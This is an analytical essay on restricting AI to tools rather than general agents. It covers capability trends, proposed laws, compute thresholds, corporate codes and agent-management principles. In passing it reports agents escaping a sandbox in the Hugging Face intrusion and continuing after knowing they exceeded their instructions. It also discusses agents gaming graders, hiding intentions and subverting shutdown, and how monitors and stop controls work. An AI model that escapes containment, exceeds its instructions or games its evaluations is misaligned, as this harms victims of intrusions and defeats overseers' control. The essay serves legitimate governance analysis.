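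This reply is convincing for concentration of power. Obedient agents could do the work that a ruler fears soldiers and officials will refuse to do, and the ruler may control how those agents are trained. The comparison is closer for misuse by ordinary customers. An agent that reliably refuses harmful requests and runs on its developer's computers may be safer than a biological tool without safeguards that anyone can download. An open-weight agent without working safeguards would combine the dangers of agents with those of downloadable tools.

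The table compares the main kinds of system, assuming similar levels of skill and the safeguards common in 2026. "Goal-free predictor" means a system like the Scientist AI, if its design works. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured most of these risks.

| Risk | General agents | Goal-free predictors | Narrow systems | Collections of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High: they can pursue unintended goals with a wide range of skills | Low: they have no goals to defend, though a scaffold can make them part of an agent | Low in most fields: they lack the skills to escape, except perhaps in hacking or persuasion | Medium: people can check plans between steps, but services may collude or together act as an agent |
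| Misuse | High: they supply labour as well as knowledge, though some refuse | Medium to high: they offer expert knowledge on any subject and depend on outside safeguards | Depends on the field: most are harmless, but some biological and chemical tools are dangerous and few have safeguards | High: together they can supply most of the skills a project needs, though each service is a place to check for misuse |
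| Concentration of power | High: they can replace people who might refuse orders | Medium: they give their owner better plans, but people must carry them out | Medium: surveillance tools, for example, reduce the number of people a ruler needs | High: they can replace whole departments if one person controls the approvals |
| Loss of human influence | High: they can take over most jobs and decisions | Medium: people still act, but may defer to advice they no longer understand | Low to medium: they replace people at particular tasks and leave other work to them | Medium to high: they can automate most work, though people may still choose the plans |
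| Accidents | High: their mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them | Medium: people can stop a mistake, but only if they recognise it | Low to medium: they are easier to test, but a failure can be severe within their field | Medium: separate critics can catch mistakes, but copies of one model share blind spots |

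## How long a tool-first period could last, and what it would buy

Restricted tools can protect people from losing control only while people use them instead of general agents. A tool-first period is a part of the transition period when restricted tools are in wide use and developers hold back general agents. Companies already sell general agents, so starting a tool-first period now would mean withdrawing those products, or at least not building stronger ones. The benefit would depend on how soon somebody else built the stronger agents anyway, and on what people did before then.

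### How quickly agents are improving

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of agents' progress, the length of the tasks they can complete. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

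A curve of this kind has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent completes half of all 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks. A user who needs reliable work therefore has to give the agent much shorter jobs than its horizon suggests.

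The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The professionals start without knowing the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than an experienced one's. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

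Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but it solved so many of the hardest tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers results above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

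On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results on a set with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole period it had measured, but 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023.

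The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

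### A week on the test, minutes at the office

Agents do much worse on the work that companies give them than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours they succeeded on 35%, up from 13%. Their horizon for this work is probably two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

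In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because performance on OpenAI's real tasks improved much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied.

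Naam's figures are good evidence that an agent with a working-week horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week, but weaker evidence about how long people have before agents become dangerous. An agent that fails at most office work could still be very good at breaking into computers, where it can easily tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

Forecasters have also brought forward the date when they expect AI to far surpass human abilities. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months, and many of their premises remain hotly contested. A delay of several months would be a large share of the remaining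 time if Kokotajlo is right, but would matter much less if the danger is ten years away.

### What a developer gains by holding back alone

Suppose the leading companies all stop building stronger agents, but developers of open-weight models carry on. In the agreement from the 2026 Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability measured. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V4 model in April, it put the model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). After roughly that long, anyone could download a model as capable as those the leading companies had stopped at and connect it to a scaffold.

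Dividing the lag by the doubling time gives the lag in doublings of task length. The result below assumes that the leaders stop at a horizon of 40 hours and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Lag behind the leaders | Doublings needed to catch up | Open-weight horizon when the leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 4 hours |

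The conversion assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found this assumption badly wrong for short tasks. For AI systems, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the conversion is reasonable for the lengths in the table.

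A company gains less time if it holds back while its main rivals continue. If its closest rival is six weeks behind, customers can buy an equally capable agent in six weeks. A company already behind its rivals gains no delay, though its restraint may still prevent accidents in its own laboratories. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models is therefore close to the longest delay that one developer's restraint can achieve.

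The delay could be somewhat longer if the followers depend on the leaders. Open-weight developers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, and they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped producing stronger models. The delay could also be shorter, because engineers who want to build agents might leave the cautious companies for less cautious ones.

A leading company also has to choose when to use its lead. If it pauses now, it uses up the lead while agents probably can't yet escape human control. If it waits until agents are more dangerous, a six-month pause could prevent more harm and safety researchers would have better tools, but the lead may be gone by then.

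A coordinated halt leaves no rival free to catch up, so it lasts as long as the participants can enforce it. If every capable developer stopped for three years, the halt would prevent ten doublings at a rate of one every 3.6 months. Those doublings would have raised the horizon from 40 hours to about 41,000, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, the horizon would have grown to about 1,900 hours, or roughly one year of work. Neither number is a forecast, but a three-year halt would clearly matter far more than a three-month lead.

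Even so, a three-year halt wouldn't delay the strongest agents by a full three years. Computers would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep having ideas, so developers could quickly make up some of the lost time once the halt ended. And if the halt covered only agents, the tools would keep improving too.

### What people could do with the time

Restricted tools could speed up the research needed to make general agents safe. A tool might search a network for signs of deception, suggest experiments or look for errors in a proof, while people chose the questions and decided what to believe. OpenAI's figures suggest that AI already does some jobs much better than others. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

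Safety research also takes judgement, which is harder to automate. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own work and had its staff score the results. According to Faisal, none of the evaluations was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close, and every model had fallen clearly short a year earlier. For now, people would still have to do much of the work of designing safety tests.

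If tools speed up safety research and the building of agents equally, they don't change which finishes first. Suppose making general agents safe would take four years without the tools and building them would take two. If the tools double the speed of both, the agents arrive in one year and the safety methods in two. The dangerous gap shrinks from two years to one but doesn't close. Developers could close it by holding agents back for another year, or by devoting more of their researchers and computers to safety.

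Researchers could also use a tool-first period to build monitors they trust, and test them before much depends on them. Bengio and colleagues warned in Singapore that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including for safety evaluations, which may make the oversight itself hard for people to check. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of safe actions would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and people would soon start ignoring them. If better training reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate.

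Researchers can't test such a monitor properly without examples of agents misbehaving, so a complete ban on agents would also slow this work. They would need at least some weak agents, in environments sealed more tightly than the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July.

The rest of society also needs time to prepare. According to the Singapore agreement, new models have abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A hospital may take months to install the repair for a flaw that a tool can find in minutes. If strong hacking agents arrived a year later, more hospitals would be ready for them. Governments could also use the time to require that agents carry an identity investigators can trace, and to decide who pays when an agent causes damage.

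More time doesn't guarantee that anyone will do these things, and a year's delay would do little for a company that doesn't use the safeguards it already has. Bengio and colleagues point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability to get companies to use those methods.

### Would the first agents arrive too strong?

The most troubling objection is that a tool-first period could make agents more dangerous once they were built. Planning tools would keep improving while nobody was allowed to build an agent that used them. The first agent could then use those tools to plan its actions, and could become powerful almost at once. This stored-up ability is sometimes called a planning overhang.

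The size of the overhang depends on how long the period lasts and how much of the tools' skill carries over to agents. If the tools' planning ability kept doubling every 3.6 months for two years while agents stayed at a horizon of 40 hours, it would go through about 6.7 doublings, a hundredfold increase. If all of that increase carried over, the first new agents could jump from a week's work to two years' work. Without the restriction, society would have seen the intermediate stages and might have stopped at one of them after an alarming accident.

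This leads some people to the radical conclusion that developers should build agents sooner and slow down planning tools instead. The argument also counts against some safety research. If a better method of understanding networks mainly makes tools more reliable planners, it also helps the first agents to use those tools. The research reduces the danger only if it also helps people understand or control agents.

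The history of agents since 2023 is some evidence against a sudden jump. GPT-4 already had wide knowledge and could write sensible plans, and people connected it to scaffolds within weeks of its release. The resulting agents barely worked. They lost track of what they were doing, repeated their mistakes and often stopped early, so being able to give good advice was evidently not enough to make a model a capable agent. Agents became useful only after companies trained models on long tasks, and even then their horizon grew step by step, from 40 minutes in December 2024 to about a working week in November 2026.

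That evidence is less reassuring now that companies have learned how to do the training. Someone who ended a tool-first period in 2029 wouldn't have to repeat two years of trial and error, and could start from a much stronger model. Open-weight agents from before the restriction would also still be available. The overhang would probably close faster than the gap did after GPT-4, but not immediately, because an agent would still have to learn which of its actions work.

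Developers could reduce the overhang by restricting the most capable planning tools as well as agents, or by releasing stronger agents in stages as the period ended. A restriction that covered only agents, and let companies improve everything else without limit, would create the largest overhang.

### Would the tools bring agents sooner?

Tools that help people do AI research could shorten the tool-first period they were meant to extend. Drexler's services, for example, were supposed to automate that research. The best current evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company.

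METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) If an open-weight developer needed 12 more months of work to catch up, tools that doubled its speed would cut that to six.

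People dispute how large the effect is. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off improvement. Allowing for that, he thinks the test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR didn't rely mainly on those scores. But outsiders can't judge the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

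Whether the finding counts against restricted tools depends on what kind of AI did the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR saying it was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by contributing on its own. This seems to count against a tool-first period, because an assistant that waits for a researcher's decision could be a restricted tool.

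But those assistants were mostly coding agents. The acceleration seems to have started around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Researchers had been using chatbots for almost three years by then, without a comparable change in Anthropic's results. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research from start to finish, under supervision. This suggests agents speed up AI research much more than chatbots do. A tool-first period that also covered coding agents inside AI companies might therefore slow the arrival of stronger agents, even if researchers kept every other tool.

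Such a rule would hurt the companies, because they would lose the systems their researchers value most. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The rule would also slow safety researchers who use the same agents. It could exempt them, but an agent that can improve a safety experiment can usually improve an ordinary training run too.

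### Practice with agents that can still fail safely

People learn a lot from accidents they survive. When an agent buys the wrong plane ticket or deletes a database, its developer learns something and the public sees what can go wrong. If agents stayed in the laboratory until they were very capable, the first serious accident might be irreversible.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports this objection, because OpenAI learned from agents that could do real damage but were too weak to do lasting harm. Between January and September 2026, the amount of work that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, and the company says growth picked up significantly after its response to the incident. A theoretical paper about agents that seek access to other people's computers would hardly have had the same effect.

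Practice hasn't always led to learning, though. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June but let the experiments continue. National governance has also lagged well behind use. Bengio and colleagues write that deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025, while rules and institutions for governing them are only beginning to emerge. If agents spread faster than people can respond to their failures, earlier practice is worth less.

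Lessons from weak agents may also stop applying to stronger ones. An organisation that had learned to catch misbehaving agents by reading their notes, for example, would be unprepared for one that hid its intentions. Practice is most useful for problems that stay the same as agents improve, such as who can switch an agent off, who is told when it causes harm, and how quickly a bank can reverse a payment.

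A tool-first period wouldn't have to remove all of this practice. Developers could keep selling agents with short horizons and few affordances, and hold back only the stronger ones. Weak agents have also come first in the gradual spread since 2024, but each lasted only months before a stronger one replaced it. A company that adopted an agent in August 2025 had one with a horizon of about three hours. By the time it had trained its staff and written its rules, agents could do a week's work. Holding agents at one level for two or three years would give organisations time to learn from it before moving on.

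### What the scenario studies assume

Several organisations have described futures in which AI stays restricted for years. They differ most in what keeps it that way.

| Scenario | What keeps AI restricted | Ends in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI pathway (Foresight Institute) | People choose controllable systems with limited agency | 2035 | Many competing developers have to keep making that choice |
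| Plateau (Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*) | Technical limits and a shortage of data and money | 2029 | Agents have already passed the limits it assumed |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce (UK Government Office for Science) | The leading systems are capable but narrow | 2030 | It dates from 2023, before companies sold working agents |

The British scenario is one of five that the Government Office for Science published to help officials plan for 2030. In it, technology companies supply capable narrow systems to many industries. Businesses profit and nobody loses control of AI, but job losses provoke a public backlash. The scenario gives reason to doubt that restricting AI would by itself give society time to adjust.

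The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five scenarios around whether AI-automated research leads rapidly to general agents and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. In one of them, Plateau, companies run out of good training data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress has levelled off and AI has settled into narrow uses. Real agents do exploit their graders, as predicted, but this hasn't stopped them from improving. In November 2026, real agents could finish a week's work, and the length of task they could complete was still doubling every few months.

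One of Plateau's endings is more relevant to a deliberate tool-first period. In late 2027 a fictional company, OmniAI, releases the weights of a powerful model but withholds the software that would make it a reliable agent. Volunteers quickly write their own. In December a research group breaks the model's guardrails against harmful retraining, and criminals then use the unrestricted agents to attack small companies and local governments. Users of real models have been writing this kind of agent software, called scaffolds, since 2023. A company that publishes its model's weights has little chance of keeping the model a tool.

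Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, is the only one of the three to imagine people deliberately choosing tools. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed researchers for its Tool AI pathway and revised drafts in response to their comments. They ask whether advanced tools that assist people could deliver many of the benefits usually expected from AGI. In the scenario, public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and pay dividends to citizens, so people would have an income even if their work lost value. The institute presents the pathway as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction.

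To make the scenario easier to test, the institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about the scenario's main milestones, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Readers can use such questions to notice early that events are departing from a scenario, but not to judge whether people would be safer if it came true, because a forecaster can predict that companies will sell more tools without having any view on loss of control.

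Nearly every expert Foresight interviewed preferred a tool-first future, at least in the near term. This surprised a commenter on the announcement, because only one of 39 people in his own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, though he noted that his question implied a permanent ban. A member of the project replied that the experts had mostly seen tools as an interim solution that would let people develop AGI later, when they were better prepared.

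An interim solution needs an end point, but 2035 is a long way off for one that depends on voluntary restraint. Developers would have to hold back general agents for at least eight years from December 2026. Without an agreement that included open-weight developers, the leading companies could expect to delay such agents by about a year at most.

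## Rules and commitments to keep AI restricted

Voluntary restraint gains so little time that people who want a longer tool-first period mostly ask for laws or treaties. Such a rule needs to specify what it restricts and how inspectors would detect violations. A simple ban on general agents does neither, because the same model can be a tool in one program and an agent in another.

### Where a limit can attach

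A rule can limit the model, through the computing power and data that developers use to train it or the abilities it ends up with. It can limit the scaffold, which is the software around the model, and the permissions the scaffold gives. It can also limit deployment, by restricting who may run the system and for what purpose.

A dozen lines of scaffolding code can turn a permitted question-answering chatbot into an agent without changing the model's parameters, so an inspector who examined only the model would miss the change.

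| What the rule limits | Example | Effect of adding a scaffold | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No training run above a set amount of computation | A model below the limit may still work well as an agent | Count chips and audit data centres |
| Abilities | No model that can break into well-defended computers | It may bring out abilities that tests of the bare model missed | Test the model with the best scaffold available |
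| Software | A person must approve every payment | A customer who writes a new scaffold can leave out the approval | Inspect the code and its logs |
| Deployment | Only licensed hospitals may run the system, and only to read scans | A licensed user may privately connect it to other tools | Check customer records and make surprise visits |

A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce all these kinds of limits. For example, it can detect and cut off an account that sends hundreds of requests at machine speed, each containing the output of the last command. Once the company publishes the weights, only the limits on the model still restrain anyone.

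A rule against training models on long tasks would address agents more directly than the other limits on the model. Agents became useful only after companies trained models this way, so under the rule customers could still write scaffolds, but the model would be poor at using them. Inspectors would need access to training records, which companies guard closely. They would also have to decide how long a practice task can be before the model learns to work as an agent.

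### Aguirre's ban on the combination

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would bar any system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Nobody can measure that combination directly, so he relies partly on limits to computing power. He would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁷ operations and systems that run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agreed to lift the caps.

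He would also make the developer of a system high in all three properties liable for the harm it caused, even if the developer had been careful. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems would have a safe harbour from this rule. Liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could claim the full amount from anyone responsible, and a developer couldn't avoid paying by blaming the customer who wrote the scaffold.

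Aguirre's proposed cap on training computation would have stopped few, if any, of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Most of them used less than a tenth of the computation the cap would allow, and they already work as general agents. The plan's liability rule depends on what a system can do rather than how much computation went into it, so better algorithms don't weaken it. But the rule relies on developers' fear of having to pay damages, and no developer could pay for a disaster on the scale Aguirre worries about.

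### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the time that support for the bill was unclear, partly because the sponsors hadn't yet released the full text.

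Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A company that tried to get around the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution, and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

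The words "can easily be modified" cover a model that would meet the definition with a short scaffold, so its developer couldn't defend it by pointing out that it only answers questions. The first definition, however, mentions breadth and ability but not autonomy. If the Scientist AI worked as well as its designers hope, it would match people across many fields and so be illegal, although it is meant to have no goals. AlphaFold would be legal because it does only one thing. The bill therefore favours narrow systems over goal-free ones, which may not be what its supporters intend.

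It is also unclear which people a system has to match. Current models probably meet the standard if it is an average adult on a wide range of written tasks, but they may not if it is the best expert in each field. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The ban also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams gives the ability to subvert shutdown commands as an example of what the bill would prohibit. Many general agents with access to a computer's settings arguably have that ability, whether or not they would use it.

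The new agency might settle such cases, since Sanders and Casar would have it supervise the removal of dangerous abilities as well as the destruction of superintelligent systems. But developers would have to decide what to build before the agency had ruled, and they could go to prison if they guessed wrong. The sponsors' summary lists no exemptions for medicine, defence or safety research. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to define but would leave most of today's agents on the market.

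### Microsoft's code and the case for containment

Companies can also restrict themselves. On 14 September Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The company wrote that it was building something useful and safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. Generality, autonomy and capability are almost exactly Aguirre's three properties.

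Most of the code governs how models behave. Its rules come first, then the policies of the business that runs the model, then the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the requirements for human control. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down and must stay within their authorised scope. They may not expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

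That last requirement is a direct response to the Hugging Face attack, but many of the agents involved knew they were exceeding their instructions and continued anyway. A written rule helps only if training makes the model follow it under pressure. Microsoft hasn't trained any model on the code and plans to start in 2027.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has argued for containment since *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He defines containment as people's ability to limit a technology, and if necessary shut it down, at any stage of its development or use. The argument for putting containment before alignment is that without it, a system is safe only if its developers got its goals right. Microsoft's new code of conduct forbids models from claiming feelings or legal personhood. Microsoft accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled but thinks that training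 a model to imitate conscious states makes containment harder, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

Suleyman also wants Microsoft to release state-of-the-art models by 2027. The two aims don't strictly contradict each other, because a leading model could also accept shutdown. But today's leading models are general agents, and Microsoft can't match them if it gives up much generality, autonomy or capability. The draft sets no limit on any of the three. When Microsoft invited comments, it asked how it could "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping necessary safety constraints. The promise to compromise will be more credible if the company withholds a product that its rivals sell.

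Outsiders would need some way to tell whether companies were keeping these commitments. Suleyman told Fortune that coordination between companies "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He also listed obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies: somebody has to find a neutral third party, define what the evaluators would do, decide when they would start and settle the details with regulators.

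### Managing agents instead of banning them

The participants in the 2026 Singapore meeting took the spread of general agents as given and set out ten principles for managing them. Three of these achieve much of what restriction is meant to achieve, and they apply mainly to the software and its deployment.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that books a work trip might be allowed to read one week of its user's calendar and spend up to $800 with two named companies, then lose both permissions when the trip is booked. Governments and companies in the United States, China and Singapore already recommend least privilege, though no regulation yet enforces it for agents. The more general the agent, the less the principle restricts it. A personal assistant that handles email, shopping and travel needs an inbox, a browser and a credit card,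 which together are enough to do serious harm.

Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point and that the agent can't tamper with the controls, so the controls have to run on a separate system that the agent can't access. In one design from IBM, operators first slow the agent's use of its tools, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and only then shut it down permanently. Stopping an agent doesn't recall an email it has sent, so some developers also group actions into bundles that people can reverse together.

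Under Singapore's framework, organisations should require human approval when a decision is high-stakes or irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually, or when an action would cross a limit the user has set. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both warned that people who see too many approval requests start approving them without looking. Anthropic's usage data is a little more encouraging. Experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agents more often, which suggests that they watch the work instead of checking each step.

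An inspector can check these measures more easily than the limits that Aguirre or Sanders propose, because permissions, logs and stop controls are ordinary software. But they can fail if a business in a hurry grants every permission with one click. The Singapore participants acknowledged a larger gap. Their controls are for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. They don't cover the kind of agent that advocates of restricted tools fear most, one that works exactly as its developers built it but effectively pursues the wrong goal.

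### Can inspectors rely on computing power?

Regulators like limits on computing power because computation leaves physical evidence. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, whereas a dangerous ability is invisible until somebody tests for it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

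In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

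Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a rule relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would miss some capable models, and that such a threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead since June.

A lower threshold wouldn't stay adequate for long. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the new threshold in about 15 months. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to inspect universities and small companies as well as the largest developers.

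This is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on monitoring large data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points to Plan A, a proposed international agreement, which assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need under 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. So a threshold may still catch the current leading model, but not a copy made a year or two later.

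In November, OpenAI proposed a different measure, the pretraining loss. Developers pretrain a language model to predict text before they train it on tasks, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this loss has tracked the arrival of new abilities since GPT-2 and could inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

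Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but thought loss was too weak to serve as a limit by itself, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that produces agents. The figures below, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show this problem. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability after all training |
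|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. It could also have done harm, because a company that can't improve its pretraining has more reason to rely on rewards, and flawed rewards are one way agents learn to chase scores. Such a limit does nearly the opposite of what supporters of restricted tools want, since it holds back the predictor but lets developers keep turning it into an agent.

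Another option is to limit the computing power a company spends on research as a whole, most of which goes on experiments instead of final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, supports this with a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

In this model, halving computing power slows progress by about 27%, and cutting it to a tenth slows progress by about 65%, even if AI does much of the labour. These figures depend on exponents that are rough guesses. But companies would find it harder to get around a limit on computing power by improving their training methods, because they need computing power to discover those methods.

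Kaplan favours combining tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Most of these measures can be checked only with access to the company, so they suit a domestic regulator better than a rival government.

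### What a strict rule would give up

What people would lose under a rule depends on which property it restricts. A ban on general agents would affect office work and programming most, while a ban on broad ability, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, would also remove chatbots that doctors and students use only for answers. Supporters reply that people can do without these benefits for a few years if the alternative is a risk of losing control permanently. That argument is weaker for someone whose illness a better system might have cured in those years, and strongest where a narrow system could do the same job.

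Banning only agents above a measured level of ability would be fairer to weaker agents' developers but hard to enforce. For example, the law could permit agents that complete tasks of up to 40 hours and forbid stronger ones. But an agent's true limit could be less than half or more than twice the measured one, and no court could comfortably send a developer to prison on that evidence. A regulator could still use the measurement to decide which systems to inspect more closely, since a mistake there would be much less serious.

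Moderate rules might even increase the use of agents. The participants in Singapore found that uncertainty about agents' reliability and security was holding back adoption. A business that doesn't trust agents today might buy one with enforced permissions and a stop control. Wider use would move society further from a tool-first period.

### Rivals who don't join

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes a common argument against restriction, that Chinese companies would keep up their pace and take the lead if American ones slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly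 change. Limits on computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

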